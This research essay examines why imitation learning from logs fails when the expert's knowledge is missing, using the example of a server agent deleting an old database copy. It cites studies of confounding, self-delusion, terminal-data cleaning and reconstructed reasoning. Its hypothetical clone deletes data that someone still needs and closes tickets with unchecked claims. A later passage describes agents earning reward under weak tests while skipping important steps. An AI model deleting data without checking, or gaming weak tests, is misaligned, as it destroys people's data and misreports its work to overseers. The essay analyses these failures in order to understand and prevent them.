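An organisation might give its agent an inventory, which it can consult when it acts, of whether anyone needs each directory. The expert knew this, but the old logs don't record it. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) analyse this arrangement in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They call the variable missing from the logs the context, and assume that it stays fixed during an episode. The agent may also practise in the real environment, but in their imitation setting it gets no feedback on how well it is doing.

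An agent that can see the context must still learn what to do with it. Suppose the inventory marks 5% of directories and the agent does not know what the mark means. In the logs, the expert deleted 95% of the time. If marks were equally common when the expert worked, the only fixed rule that fits the logs is to delete unless there is a mark. If half the directories had marks and the expert deleted half the time, "delete the marked ones" and "delete the unmarked ones" would fit equally well. The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If each context is as common for the agent as it was for the expert, the records cannot rule out any fixed rule that reproduces the expert's overall behaviour.

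The agent's problem gets harder if the contexts may have been more or less common in the expert's day than they are now. Perhaps 95% of directories had marks then, and a mark meant that nobody needed the copy. The logs would look the same, and the agent would have to choose between the right rule and its opposite. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove in their second theorem that such pairs of rules exist whenever there are at least as many contexts as actions and the context does not affect how the environment responds. The data are equally consistent with both rules, and each rule is the best possible for one goal and the worst possible for another.

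The deletion meets the condition about the environment. `rm` succeeds silently whether or not anybody needed the data, so you can't learn anything about *u* from its output.

Their third theorem covers goals that are the same in every context. If every context the agent will meet also occurs in the expert's data, any rule that reproduces the expert's overall behaviour is optimal. Restarting a failed service comes close to this case, since everybody wants the service running and the context mainly affects which command will restart it. The value of deleting `main.old`, by contrast, depends entirely on the context.

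In a simulated recommender system, researchers trained an imitator on 100 expert trajectories and varied how much its users differed from the expert's. The imitator reached the best possible score when the mix of users was the same, but it learned a disastrous policy when the mix was a mirror image of the expert's, even though by its own measure it had matched the expert.

When the researchers also gave the agent a reward, it could use the expert's data even under a strong shift. A developer could reward a server agent for leaving needed data intact on a test machine, but whoever built the machine would first have to decide which data somebody needed, and so supply the information that the logs omit.

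### An agent's own command as evidence

The expert deletes data only when she knows that nobody needs it, so a deletion in her logs is strong evidence that the data was not needed. A model trained on her logs may learn this pattern. When the model acts as an agent, each command it issues becomes part of the history it sees at the next step, so it may wrongly infer from its own deletion that nobody needed the data.

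Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees her open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. A model of her behaviour that does not know where the prize is chooses a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would treat hers, it will be certain that the prize is in the box it chose, although the true probability is still one half.

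The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*). An observed action is evidence about whatever caused it, while an action that the model chose without knowing *u* is no evidence about *u*. For the thousand deletions:

*p*(needed | the expert deleted) = 0

*p*(needed | do(delete)) = 0.05

The difference affects what the clone does next. Suppose the expert usually finishes the job by deleting the off-site archive of the old copy and closing the ticket with "no longer in use". After the clone makes its own deletion, its history looks just like hers, so it also deletes the archive and closes the ticket. If it treated its own deletion as an intervention, it would still account for a 5% chance of error, which is a reason to keep the archive.

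The same thing happens when the clone skips a check. In the example where the expert relies on memory half the time, the expert skips the check only when they already know the answer. A clone that skips it at random produces the same history, so no one can tell from the history whether the answer was known or guessed.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer task, with five slot-machine arms. One arm pays out three times in four and the others once in four. The expert knows the best arm and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it plays arm 3 and gets nothing. Correctly updated, the probability that arm 3 is best falls to about 0.08. If the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to about 0.33, because the choice outweighs the bad result.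 In two of the paper's three sample runs with this error, the imitator settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best arm in all three.

The researchers argue that language models face the same problem, since a model's own words appear in the same text as everyone else's. They warn that adding such text to the training data would confirm the model's errors. In system administration, this would happen if an organisation collected its agent's sessions as new demonstrations. The next clone would then learn from deletions that nobody had checked at all.

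The evidence for self-delusion here is a mathematical argument and a simulation of a small game, not a test of trained language models on servers. The researchers also say the effect is small when the agent's observations are very informative about the hidden variable.

### What practice and expert help can recover

Ortega and colleagues show how to train an imitator that avoids self-delusion. The agent predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. An expert who knows *u* reveals what she would have done, and training scores the agent's prediction against her answer. The episode continues from the agent's action, so the agent learns what the expert would do in situations created by its own mistakes.

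This requires an expert who is available during training, and stored logs cannot replace her. If the agent chooses something the expert did not, the rest of the log no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to a log that begins with the agent's choice does not solve this, because *u* may have been different on that occasion. The problem remains even if the logs contain every possible sequence of commands.

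Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied an agent that never sees the context but can look back over the whole episode. They compared off-policy methods such as behaviour cloning, which learn only from the expert's records, with on-policy methods, which also learn from the agent's own attempts. On-policy methods can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually identifies the context and the agent can recover from its early mistakes.

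The proofs show why the two families differ. For one kind of on-policy method, the long-run shortfall is at most the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by how much performance the expert loses in recovering from a mistake. For off-policy methods, the bound adds up the errors from the start of the episode. In some problems, a clone's error on the expert's data shrinks to zero as the episode goes on, but its performance never matches the expert's.

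In their version of the slot-machine task, an on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner succeeded with some settings, but a slight change could make it choose an arm at random and repeat it for the rest of the episode, which the researchers call latching. When it latched with five arms, it was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. The researchers also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. A clone given the last five steps of history performed worse than one without them.

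Deleting `main.old` fails both conditions. The first fails because the empty output of `rm` is as uninformative as feedback that is wrong exactly half the time in the slot-machine task, from which no method can learn the right arm. The second fails because the shell has no undo, and a guarantee about long-run averages is little help to whoever needed the data.

Vuorio and colleagues' method works without the expert's help. Their agent explores the environment to learn how the hidden variable affects the environment's responses. It uses this to infer the hidden variable in the expert's records, learns how she acts for each value, and makes the same inference when it acts. The method needs a hidden variable that stays fixed during an episode and affects what the environment does. They note that self-delusion is worst when most of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the expert's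 actions and little from the environment, which is the case on db03. They also prove that stored demonstrations can be enough in theory, but only with infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and containing every action in every state infinitely often. An administrator's logs can't meet these conditions, because they are finite and some actions, such as deleting a particular directory, are usually done only once.

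Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, bring several of these settings together. They distinguish information that the expert had but the data omit from noise that neither the expert nor the learner could see. Their example is an airline whose pricing staff know the seasonal patterns but not the fluctuating costs that also affect the final prices. Their method can remove the effect of the noise using only stored demonstrations, provided that the noise is added to the action and that noise at one time is unrelated to noise at distant times.

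The method's target is the expert's average action given the history, which is taken to be the best target for an imitator without her knowledge. The method can't identify the facts she knew. An airline could charge the average of two ticket prices, but no command is halfway between deleting a directory and keeping it. On db03, the method's target would be the same 95%.

The table compares the five settings. In each one, the expert sees all or part of the hidden variable, which the stored records omit.

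| Analysis | Does the agent see the hidden variable when it acts? | What it has besides the records |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | A causal diagram |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Yes | Practice, with or without a reward |
| Swamy and colleagues, on-policy methods | No, but it may infer it over time | Practice, or an expert who corrects it |
| Vuorio and colleagues | No, but it may infer it over time | Exploration of the environment |
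| Shao and colleagues | No, but the history may give clues | Assumptions about the noise |

Having an expert correct the agent during training would do little to help with the first deletion on db03. She would say "delete" 95% of the time and "leave it" the rest, and the agent would still have no way to tell which case it was facing.

### Whether pretraining fills the gap

The learners in these proofs start from nothing, whereas language models have already been trained on vast amounts of text, including manuals, incident reports and arguments about backups, before they are given a shell log. One might expect that text to cover what the log leaves out.

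Pretraining lets a language model work out that "in use by billing" is a reason to keep a directory, so it would not have to guess what a mark in the inventory means. This removes much of the difficulty that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. Pretraining can also supply the general rule of asking before deleting old data.

A model's general knowledge cannot supply the particular fact that the colleague gave her in the chat. A knowledgeable model may notice visible differences between two occasions that a simpler one would miss, but the thousand occasions look alike by assumption, so general knowledge cannot pick out the 50. Having a model write its guess at the expert's reason into each record does not help either, because a guess based on *h* alone would be the same for all thousand.

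Fine-tuning on the logs may even weaken a model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to ask before deleting. Suppose the model initially asks first in half of such cases. The logs contain 950 deletions with no question before them, because the administrator asked her questions in the chat. Each of these examples makes the model more likely to delete without asking. A few examples might leave the tendency to ask largely intact. We can infer the direction of the change from the logs, but not how quickly it would happen in a real model.

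### Whether the agent can look the context up

An agent with access to the chat, the dashboard and the inventory can often find out what the administrator knew. Looking this up works better than relying on pretraining alone, because it adds the missing fact to the history before the agent acts.

The clone does not learn to check from logs that record none of the expert's checks. The habit must come from elsewhere, such as an instruction, other training, or software that blocks the deletion until the agent has the result of a check. If one of these made the agent run a reliable check nine times out of ten, and it otherwise acted like the clone, its harmful deletions would fall from 47.5 to 4.75. If the check also missed one needed copy in ten, the total would be 9.25.

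An agent does better with both pretraining and access to the chat or the inventory than with either alone. It knows from pretraining which question to ask and how to interpret the answer, and it finds the answer in the chat or the inventory. The logs then don't help it decide whether to delete, but it can still learn from them where the data directories are and how people on this team name their old copies.

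When nobody can provide the answer, perhaps because the one colleague who knows is on leave, the agent can choose a reversible step, such as renaming the directory and waiting a week for complaints. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test for imitability to several actions in a row. It shows that a sequence can match the expert's performance even when the agent cannot copy an earlier action properly, provided that later actions stop the mistake from affecting the outcome. The agent could do this by restoring a renamed directory, but no later command could undo a deletion.

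### Whether the history usually reveals the answer

The averaging does no harm if the visible history determines *u*. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that in many domains the observations are rich enough to make self-delusion unimportant. Kumor and colleagues give an example of a driver who reacts to car horns. The recording omits the horns but shows the cars in front, behind and to the side, and their positions determine whether a horn sounds. The learner can therefore copy the driver perfectly from those positions. Without the side camera, its score falls from 1 to 0.5.

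Much terminal work is like the version with all the cameras, because the record can include what the administrator reacted to. An administrator who repairs a broken configuration file is usually reacting to an error message, so the objection is much stronger for session recordings, which include the message, than for shell histories, which list only the commands. If the visible history showed whether the copy was needed on 900 of the thousand occasions, and needed copies were as common in the other 100 as in the full thousand, the clone would make 4.75 harmful deletions instead of 47.5.

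An imperfect clue helps much less. Suppose every session includes a directory listing, and recent dates appear on 40 of the 50 copies that somebody needs, but also on 95 of the 950 that nobody needs. The expert knows which copies are safe to delete, so she deletes 95 of the 135 with recent dates, or about 70%, and about 99% of the others. The clone copies both rates and makes about 38 harmful deletions, only a fifth fewer than without the clue. An agent that always takes the most probable action still deletes every copy, including all 50 that somebody needs. A cautious rule that left every recently changed copy alone would destroy only 10 of those 50, but the expert did not need that rule, so she never followed it.

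Real logs may contain the fewest clues to what an administrator knew in sessions where she relied on memory, which is where the agent needs those clues most. An administrator who is unsure about a directory lists its contents, and the log records the output. If she already knows that nobody uses the directory, she has no reason to look, so the log has no listing for the agent to learn from.

Recording more variables is not always a safe remedy. In another version of the driving example, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left to the data. That driver also reacted to the hidden tail light, so his braking looked like a useful clue to it. But the weather, which the data omitted, affected both his braking and the outcome. A clone that used all the recorded variables missed the expert's distribution of outcomes by 0.29, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, while an imitator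 that ignored the car on the left missed it by 0.002. The researchers knew which variable to leave out because they had drawn the causal diagram themselves, but shell logs do not include such a diagram.

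## How checks are lost when recordings become training data

When an administrator doubts her memory and runs a command to check before she deletes something, the log records the check, and an agent could learn it from there. But raw recordings are full of typing errors, waiting and private details, so developers clean them before use. They may remove the check too, because a command that changed nothing looks like clutter.

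TerminalWorld (May 2026) documents such a cleaning in detail. Chu and colleagues collected 80,870 public recordings from asciinema's site and used them to build a benchmark, a set of test tasks that measures how well agents perform. They did not produce a training set or train a model on the benchmark, but anyone who wanted demonstrations from the same recordings would face the same clutter and might remove it in the same way.

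### From 80,870 recordings to 1,530 tasks

The first round of filtering removed 88% of the recordings, leaving 9,492. A combined screen for trivial and sensitive material removed about 37% of the original collection. It covered recordings that had fewer than three commands, lasted only seconds, exposed passwords or personal details, or contained destructive commands such as `rm -rf *`. Another 27% were dropped because they involved text editors or other full-screen or graphical programs. A language model then scored the recordings for quality, which removed a further 8% as aimless exploration, such as repeated `ls` and `cat`. Under 1% were dropped because they depended on online resources that had disappeared. These shares add up to about 73%, which leaves roughly 12,000 of the removed recordings unexplained.

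Each filter makes sense for a benchmark, whose makers have to publish the tasks, run them many times on a disposable copy of a Linux system, and grade the results with a program. They can't publish somebody's password, easily replay an hour in a text editor as a list of commands, or grade a session that had no result.

The same filters would do more damage to a set of demonstrations. Care matters most with destructive commands, and a model cannot learn to delete things safely from expert demonstrations that contain no deletions. A developer might still accept that loss in the hope that the agent will delete less. The ban on full-screen programs would remove sessions in which an administrator watched the machine's load in `top`, a live display of running processes. It would also have removed Christine's near miss with the two backup lines, because she made and corrected the mistake in a text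 editor.

The filter for exploration could remove the cases in which a check changed the outcome. Suppose an administrator logs in to delete an old copy, lists the directory, finds that a reporting program still has files open there, and logs out. In the recording, she appears to have looked around and achieved nothing. If a developer discards such sessions and keeps those that end in a deletion, the data will have no examples of deciding not to delete, and a clone trained on them will delete every time. Nobody can tell how many of the roughly 6,500 recordings in that 8% were of this kind. Most were probably idle browsing, but a transcript of idle browsing can be identical to one of a justified decision to leave things alone.

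### Cleaning a careful session

After filtering, a language model extracted from each recording an instruction stating the intended result and a clean script that achieves it. Chu and colleagues removed typos, failed attempts and redundant commands in the process. An invented session on db03, longer than the original three lines, illustrates the possible effect. This time the administrator is less sure of herself and mistypes the directory's name once.

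| Command | What she learned or did | Likely result of cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| `cd /srv/postgres` | Moved to the data directory | Becomes part of a full path |
| `ls -l` | Saw `main.old` and its date | Removed as redundant |
| `df -h .` | Saw that the disk was 94% full | Removed as redundant |
| `lsof +D main.old` | Found no program with files open there | Removed as redundant |
| `rm -rf main.odl` | Deleted nothing, because of the misspelling | Removed as a typo |
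| `df -h .` | Saw that the disk was still 94% full | Removed as a duplicate |
| `rm -rf main.old` | Deleted the old copy | Kept |
| `df -h .` | Saw that the disk was now 61% full | Removed as a duplicate |

One line survives:

```
rm -rf /srv/postgres/main.old
```

The second `df` was the most important command in this session. The command `rm -f` prints no error when a file does not exist, so the mistyped deletion looked like a successful one. She found the mistake only because `df` showed that the disk was as full as before. Once the typo is removed from the recording, the second `df` looks redundant, and the recording no longer shows why to check that a deletion freed space.

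TerminalWorld uses a language model to identify redundant commands, and the model might well keep `lsof`, which the example removes. But this whole session would probably be excluded before the cleaning stage, because it contains a destructive command and depends on a private server.

Even if `lsof` were still in a script after the earlier stages, nothing in the later stages would keep it there. An agent rebuilt a suitable machine for each script and accepted it only if the script ran without error, which worked for 5,035 tasks. `lsof` normally reports failure when it finds no open files, so this reassuring result would halt a script that stops at the first error.

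The agent then wrote tests by comparing the machine's files before and after the script ran. The tests had to pass when the whole script ran, fail when nothing ran, and fail at least once when the agent left out part of the script. These trials reduced the collection to 1,530 tasks. They are a sound way to catch incomplete work, but `lsof` changes no files, so a test that examines only files cannot detect its absence. A check is more easily preserved when it is the purpose of the session. If the administrator had logged in to find out which programs were using `main.old`, the script would have had to write the answer to a file, where a test could have found it.

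Three of the researchers compared 150 finished tasks with the original recordings and judged by majority vote that 90.7% were faithful to the user's intent. This is good evidence that the tasks match what users were trying to do, but not that they preserve the users' precautions. The task "remove the old copy" would count as faithful to the session above, even though it mentions no precautions.

The cleaning removed checks from the human scripts, which may partly explain why the benchmark found little overlap between the commands that agents and people used. For each task that an agent solved, Chu and colleagues divided the number of different commands that the agent and the cleaned script shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 21.4%, and they conclude that agents solve tasks in their own way instead of copying people. They give convincing examples, such as a task where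 the person used one network program and the agents used another. But the cleaned script for db03 contains only `rm`, so an agent that ran `ls`, `df`, `lsof` and `rm` would score 25%, although it had worked much as the administrator did. An agent that deleted the directory without looking would score 100%.

Recovering those checks would require going back to the original recordings. Out of respect for the people who made the recordings, TerminalWorld distributes only the finished tasks, with links to the originals. If someone deletes their recording, the link stops working.

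### The sessions that people choose to share

Chu and colleagues say they could extract clean scripts because most of the recordings are "pre-planned showcases rather than messy debugging sessions". They count it as an advantage that people uploaded the sessions voluntarily and so vetted them first, which is probably right for a benchmark.

The maker of a showcase has usually done the task before. She has already found out which commands work, often on a machine where mistakes do little harm, and she starts recording after most of the uncertainty has gone. Christine expected a similar production run after a week of rehearsal, but her test machines had their own logs, and a published recording normally comes without logs of the rehearsal.

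Presenters also run some commands for their audience. A presenter may run `ls` after creating a file to show it to viewers, even though she has no doubt that it is there. A model could still learn a useful routine from this, but a researcher who counted every `ls` as a check would overestimate how careful presenters are.

Administrators are also unlikely to publish recordings of the work where caution matters most. A session on a customer's live database is full of confidential names, and few employers would allow it on a public site. Even before any filtering, public recordings therefore tend to show tools that people are proud of and machines that nobody depends on.

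### Training pipelines that do without human recordings

The concern so far assumes that developers train agents on human sessions, but several recent terminal-agent projects hardly use them. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *TMAX* that real terminal data is often scarce or proprietary, so researchers have models invent tasks and usually have models carry them out too.

| Project | What people contributed | Who ran the commands | Treatment of long or redundant sessions |
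|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues (benchmark only) | Terminal recordings | People | A model removes redundant commands |
| Cheng and colleagues | Written guides | An existing model | Guidance steers it away from exploring |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Forum threads and manuals, among other sources | Versions of the model itself | Shorter solutions earn more |
| Ivison and colleagues | A scheme of task types | The model in training | Only the outcome earns a reward |

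In *Terminal-World*, a separate project despite its name, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,723 tasks from guides that people had written to help agents with particular kinds of work. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each task, with step-by-step guidance because it tended to produce long, redundant sessions when left to explore freely. They kept both failed and successful attempts. A model also produced the 490,520 sessions in Nemotron-Terminal, the largest terminal dataset in their comparison.

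Cheng and colleagues deleted the guidance before training their own models on the sessions. Their models therefore learned from a teacher model that had been given information they could not see. This is the same problem as in the db03 logs, except that it was created on purpose. It is milder here because the guidance came from the task's wording and the written guide, so it contained general procedure, which a model can learn from many examples, and no secret about the particular machine. But the model may also learn not to look around, which made sense only for a teacher that had the guidance.

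Training on the shorter sessions did not visibly lower benchmark scores. The largest of the resulting models solved 31.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, on a single attempt. A model of the same size, trained on about 85 times as many sessions from the same teacher, scored 4.5 points lower. The tasks in the two datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploring less.

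The company Reflection released its model Beam in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on sessions from an earlier version of Reflection's model, followed by a long phase of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. When two solutions are both correct, Beam's scoring favours the one with less text.

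The tests determine whether such a penalty discourages checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct solution earns 1 point, that running `lsof` and reading its output loses 0.002 points, and that a program is using the directory in one task out of twenty. If the test fails an agent that deletes a directory in use, checking first gains 0.05 points on average, which is 25 times the penalty, so training will encourage it. Checking gains nothing if the test only verifies that the directory is gone, and training will gradually discourage it.

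Some of Reflection's practice tasks favour checking, because they contain hidden faults and subtle traps that an agent will miss if it does not look. But Reflection also discards tasks that lack necessary context, and it requires that tests enforce only constraints that the agent could have found in the instructions or on the machine. These rules are fair to the agent and keep the scores free of noise. They also mean that the agent rarely practises in situations like the one on db03, where the instruction seems complete, the machine looks normal, and only a colleague knows that somebody still needs the data.

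Earlier in Beam's training, Reflection used questions from technical forums, which it rewrote with "personal and site-specific context removed". On db03, the deletion was safe mostly because of site-specific context. But the rewriting also made the questioner's implicit assumptions explicit, which adds some of the reasoning that a command log would lack.

Ivison and colleagues did not penalize length in their main method. They rewarded only the outcome, on 13,565 invented tasks, and they skipped training on example solutions for the most recent base models. The model's output grew longer over the first 150 rounds of training while its performance improved, and it continued to use 25 to 30 steps per task. When they trained the same model on some collections of easier tasks, the number of steps fell. Training therefore does not always shorten sessions, and hard tasks seem to keep agents working.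 The extra output may not be safety checks, though. A language model reviewed the tasks and judged that 76.4% of them had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and the researchers had to repair those tests. An agent trained with a weak test can earn the reward while skipping steps that matter.

These projects considerably limit the concern about cleaning. None of the three that trained a model describes using recordings of administrators at work, so they had no administrator's checks to remove. The record of a model's session in a sandbox is also more complete than that of a person's session, because the model cannot look at a second screen or remember earlier events. But a sandbox without colleagues or a history gives the agent nothing to ask about, so it prevents the loss of checks mainly by removing the reasons to make them. The evidence also comes from developers who publish their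 methods. Reflection bought some of its tasks from vendors, and companies that hold proprietary recordings have little reason to describe them.

### Recording employees at Meta

In April 2026, Meta began installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US employees to record human work on a large scale (Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026, carrying Reuters' account of internal memos). The tool captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anybody's performance.

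Such a tool could record some of what a terminal recorder misses. RTÉ lists the chat service Slack among the hundreds of sites the tool covered. On db03, it might have captured the administrator's question to her colleague as she typed it, and perhaps the dashboard, if a snapshot coincided with her visit. In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that he wanted agents to see where employees "felt the need to intervene", so that the agents could do better next time. These interventions are valuable because they mark steps that a person refused to let happen.

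Employees objected from the start. When Bosworth told them they could not opt out, the most popular reply was "This makes me super uncomfortable", according to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*. Workers worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In May they left flyers in several offices calling the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web (2026). By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition. Meta then offered to let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Boing Boing's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026), which cites the BBC's report on an internal memo.

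The programme stopped on 22 June, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes a spokesperson who said Meta had no indication of improper access. The petition had passed 1,800 signatures by 22 June or soon after. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if Meta revived it.

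Little is known about what Meta did with the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which follows reporting by Business Insider, says that a manager told staff in July that the data had not gone into the latest models. That same month, Bosworth reportedly called the data more useful than the company had expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data for experiments or testing, but the company has not explained. The episode shows that a large developer wanted human recordings badly enough to make them compulsory, but not that the recordings improved an agent.

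It also suggests that privacy filtering would cause the next losses. If Meta or another company revives such a programme, it will have good reason to delete private conversations before training on the rest. A filter that removed the chat on db03 would protect two people's privacy but also delete the colleague's answer.

### Working under observation

Meta told employees in one memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". This assumes that people work the same way when they know they are being recorded. Meta's employees knew, since the tool showed an icon on the screen, which some of them nicknamed the Eye of Sauron. None of the published accounts measures how their work changed.

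An administrator who expects a reviewer to read her session may leave a record of more checks than usual, or fewer. She may run `ls` and `lsof` where she would normally trust her memory, so her recordings would contain more checks than her ordinary work. Or she may stop typing candid questions into the chat and ask her colleague in person, which would make her look careless in the recordings even though she is just as careful as before.

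The second possibility makes a missing trace weaker evidence that a check was skipped. The earlier calculation assumed that a check would leave a trace nine times out of ten, so finding none lowered a reader's confidence that the check was done from 80% to 29%. If recording leads people to move so many conversations out of the chat that only half of the checks leave a trace, that confidence should fall only to 67%. A reader who doesn't know that people have changed their habits will still arrive at 29%.

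Meta's pause button could have a similar effect on which work remains in the data. The company meant it for sensitive tasks, so an administrator would be right to press it before opening a customer's database or typing a password. If she resumed recording half an hour later, the data might be missing the riskiest part of her day.

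## Reconstructing the missing reasons from behaviour

When nobody recorded why the administrator deleted `main.old` and nobody can interview her, a developer can have a language model propose a reason. This is reconstructed reasoning, which a model, or sometimes a person, writes after the fact to explain a recorded action. The developer places it between the history and the command in each training example, so the clone learns to write a reason before it acts.

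Models are trained on many explanations of why people delete things, so they can easily produce plausible reasons, but choosing among those reasons is much harder.

### Scoring a reason by the action it predicts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, propose a way to choose. Their experts are mostly programs that play games almost perfectly and never explain a move. Let *x* be the situation, *y* the expert's action and *z* the reasoning in between. Nobody observes *z*, so the researchers treat it as a latent variable, a quantity they can infer only from its effects. The student, the model in training, reasons first and then acts, so

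*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first factor is how likely the student is to think of this reason in this situation. The second is how likely it is to take the action after reasoning that way. Summing over all possible reasons would give the probability of the action, but *z* can be any piece of text, so nobody can compute the sum. LeAct works with samples instead:

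1. The student reads the situation and a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations.
2. The program hides that description and measures how probable the expert's action is when the student has only the situation and one of the explanations.
3. It compares this with the action's probability when the student reasons unaided, averaged over four attempts. The score is Δ = log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*).
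4. It keeps the two best explanations, provided that their scores are above zero.
5. Training teaches the student to write these explanations and then choose the expert's action. The improved student writes new explanations, for up to three rounds.

Suppose a student reasoning unaided would give the deletion on db03 a probability of 0.5. This number and the others in this table are invented.

| Proposed reason | Probability of the deletion, given the reason | Score |
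|---|---|---|
| A colleague has confirmed that nobody needs the old copy | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| The disk is getting full | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Deleting data is risky, so it is better to wait | 0.20 | −0.92 |

LeAct would keep the first two.

The researchers tested the method with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on six games and on BuilderBench, a simulation in which a robot arm stacks cubes. They compared it with behaviour cloning without reasoning, and with expert iteration, in which the student reasons before choosing and training keeps the attempts that come closest to the expert's. For most of the games, they measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the student, so the best score is zero.

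In the smallest version of Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker with about 4,000 situations, plain cloning did better than LeAct (0.003 against 0.016, where lower is better) because the student could memorise the answers. In the largest version, with about 80,000 situations, LeAct reached 0.092, while cloning and expert iteration stopped at about 0.5. In a mid-sized version, picking explanations at random gave worse play. In Liar's Dice, a student without the scoring step stopped at 0.439, and one with it reached 0.002.

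The robot results were less favourable, and the robot data more closely resembles a shell log. A game solver gives a probability for every possible move, but the robot demonstrations, which came from larger language models, contain one action per step, as a log does. The researchers therefore replaced the probabilities with points for choosing the right kind of move, the right cube and the right position. On 26 tasks for which a successful demonstration existed, the LeAct student placed an average of 35% of the cubes in a single attempt, down from 54% before this training. It improved only when the best of 64 attempts was counted, from 82% to 89%. The single-attempt result matters more for an agent administering a system, because further attempts don't undo the deletion of a wrong directory. On 20 tasks that none of the larger models had solved, however, the student improved from 48% to 58%.

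### Missing reasoning and missing facts

In the poker games, the student sees its own card, the shared card and the bets so far, which is everything the solver used. One explanation that survived the scoring is that the player's card does not match the shared card and the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand. Every fact in that explanation was already in *x*, and the student could work out the missing reasoning.

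On db03 the facts are missing as well as the reasons. Reasoning about the `rm` line cannot establish what the colleague answered. *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), which obtains reasons by questioning experts in live conversation, argues that model-written data cannot add expert knowledge that the model lacks. That is right about the colleague's answer, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since LeAct's students learned to play far better from the solver's moves combined with their own explanations.

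The score cannot establish this either, because it depends only on the situation, the action, the proposed reason and the student. The hurried colleague who checked nothing would have left the same situation and action, so "A colleague has confirmed that nobody needs the old copy" would also score 0.64 in his session, where it is false.

The full mathematics behind LeAct includes a second factor, which the method drops:

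ρ = *p*(*z* | *x*) / *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*)

Here *q* is the probability that the model writes this explanation after being told the action. A reason that the model is likely to write only after being told the action has a small ρ. Yang and colleagues warn about rationalisation, in which an explanation sounds right but has no causal link to the action. They leave out ρ because it is hard to compute for free text, and they argue that including it would rarely change the ranking in their tasks.

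Restoring ρ could change the ranking on db03. Suppose the student generates the colleague's confirmation in 1% of its attempts when it does not know about the deletion and in 40% when it does, and that the rates for the full disk are 30% and 20%. Then ρ is 0.025 for the confirmation and 1.5 for the disk. The complete weight multiplies ρ by the ratio of probabilities behind the score, which gives 1.9 × 0.025, or about 0.05, for the confirmation and 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 for the disk. The full disk now ranks well above the confirmation, even though the colleague really did give that confirmation in the constructed session. Restoring ρ would penalise hindsight, but it would also penalise a true reason that nobody could have guessed.

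### Reasoning added to recordings of people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recruited annotators to record tasks on their own computers and published 22,625 of these demonstrations, which average almost 19 steps. The annotators described the goal of each task, and the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then added the reasoning for each step.

Claude compared the screen before and after each action and marked steps that were wrong or redundant. It also rewrote vague goals, graded the recordings, and wrote the thoughts that might have led to each action. While writing the thoughts, it could see the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the action itself, with a red marker where the person had clicked. Training skipped the faulty steps, but the reasoning at later steps could mention the mistake and correct it. Ordinary cleaning would discard this context. In a session with a mistyped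 `rm`, for example, the clone could learn why the administrator looked at the free disk space again. But Claude might still mark a check as redundant if it changed nothing on the screen.

A model trained on about 27,000 recordings without the added reasoning completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. With the full recipe, the figure was 18.5%. The recipe also added more screenshots of earlier steps and other kinds of training data, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the reasoning. The researchers also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, and report that the step in which Claude looked for errors was important to the gains. These scores are old. *OpenGCUA* (2026) tests current models on a later version of the benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully completed 46.3% of the tasks, but scores on the two versions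 are not comparable.

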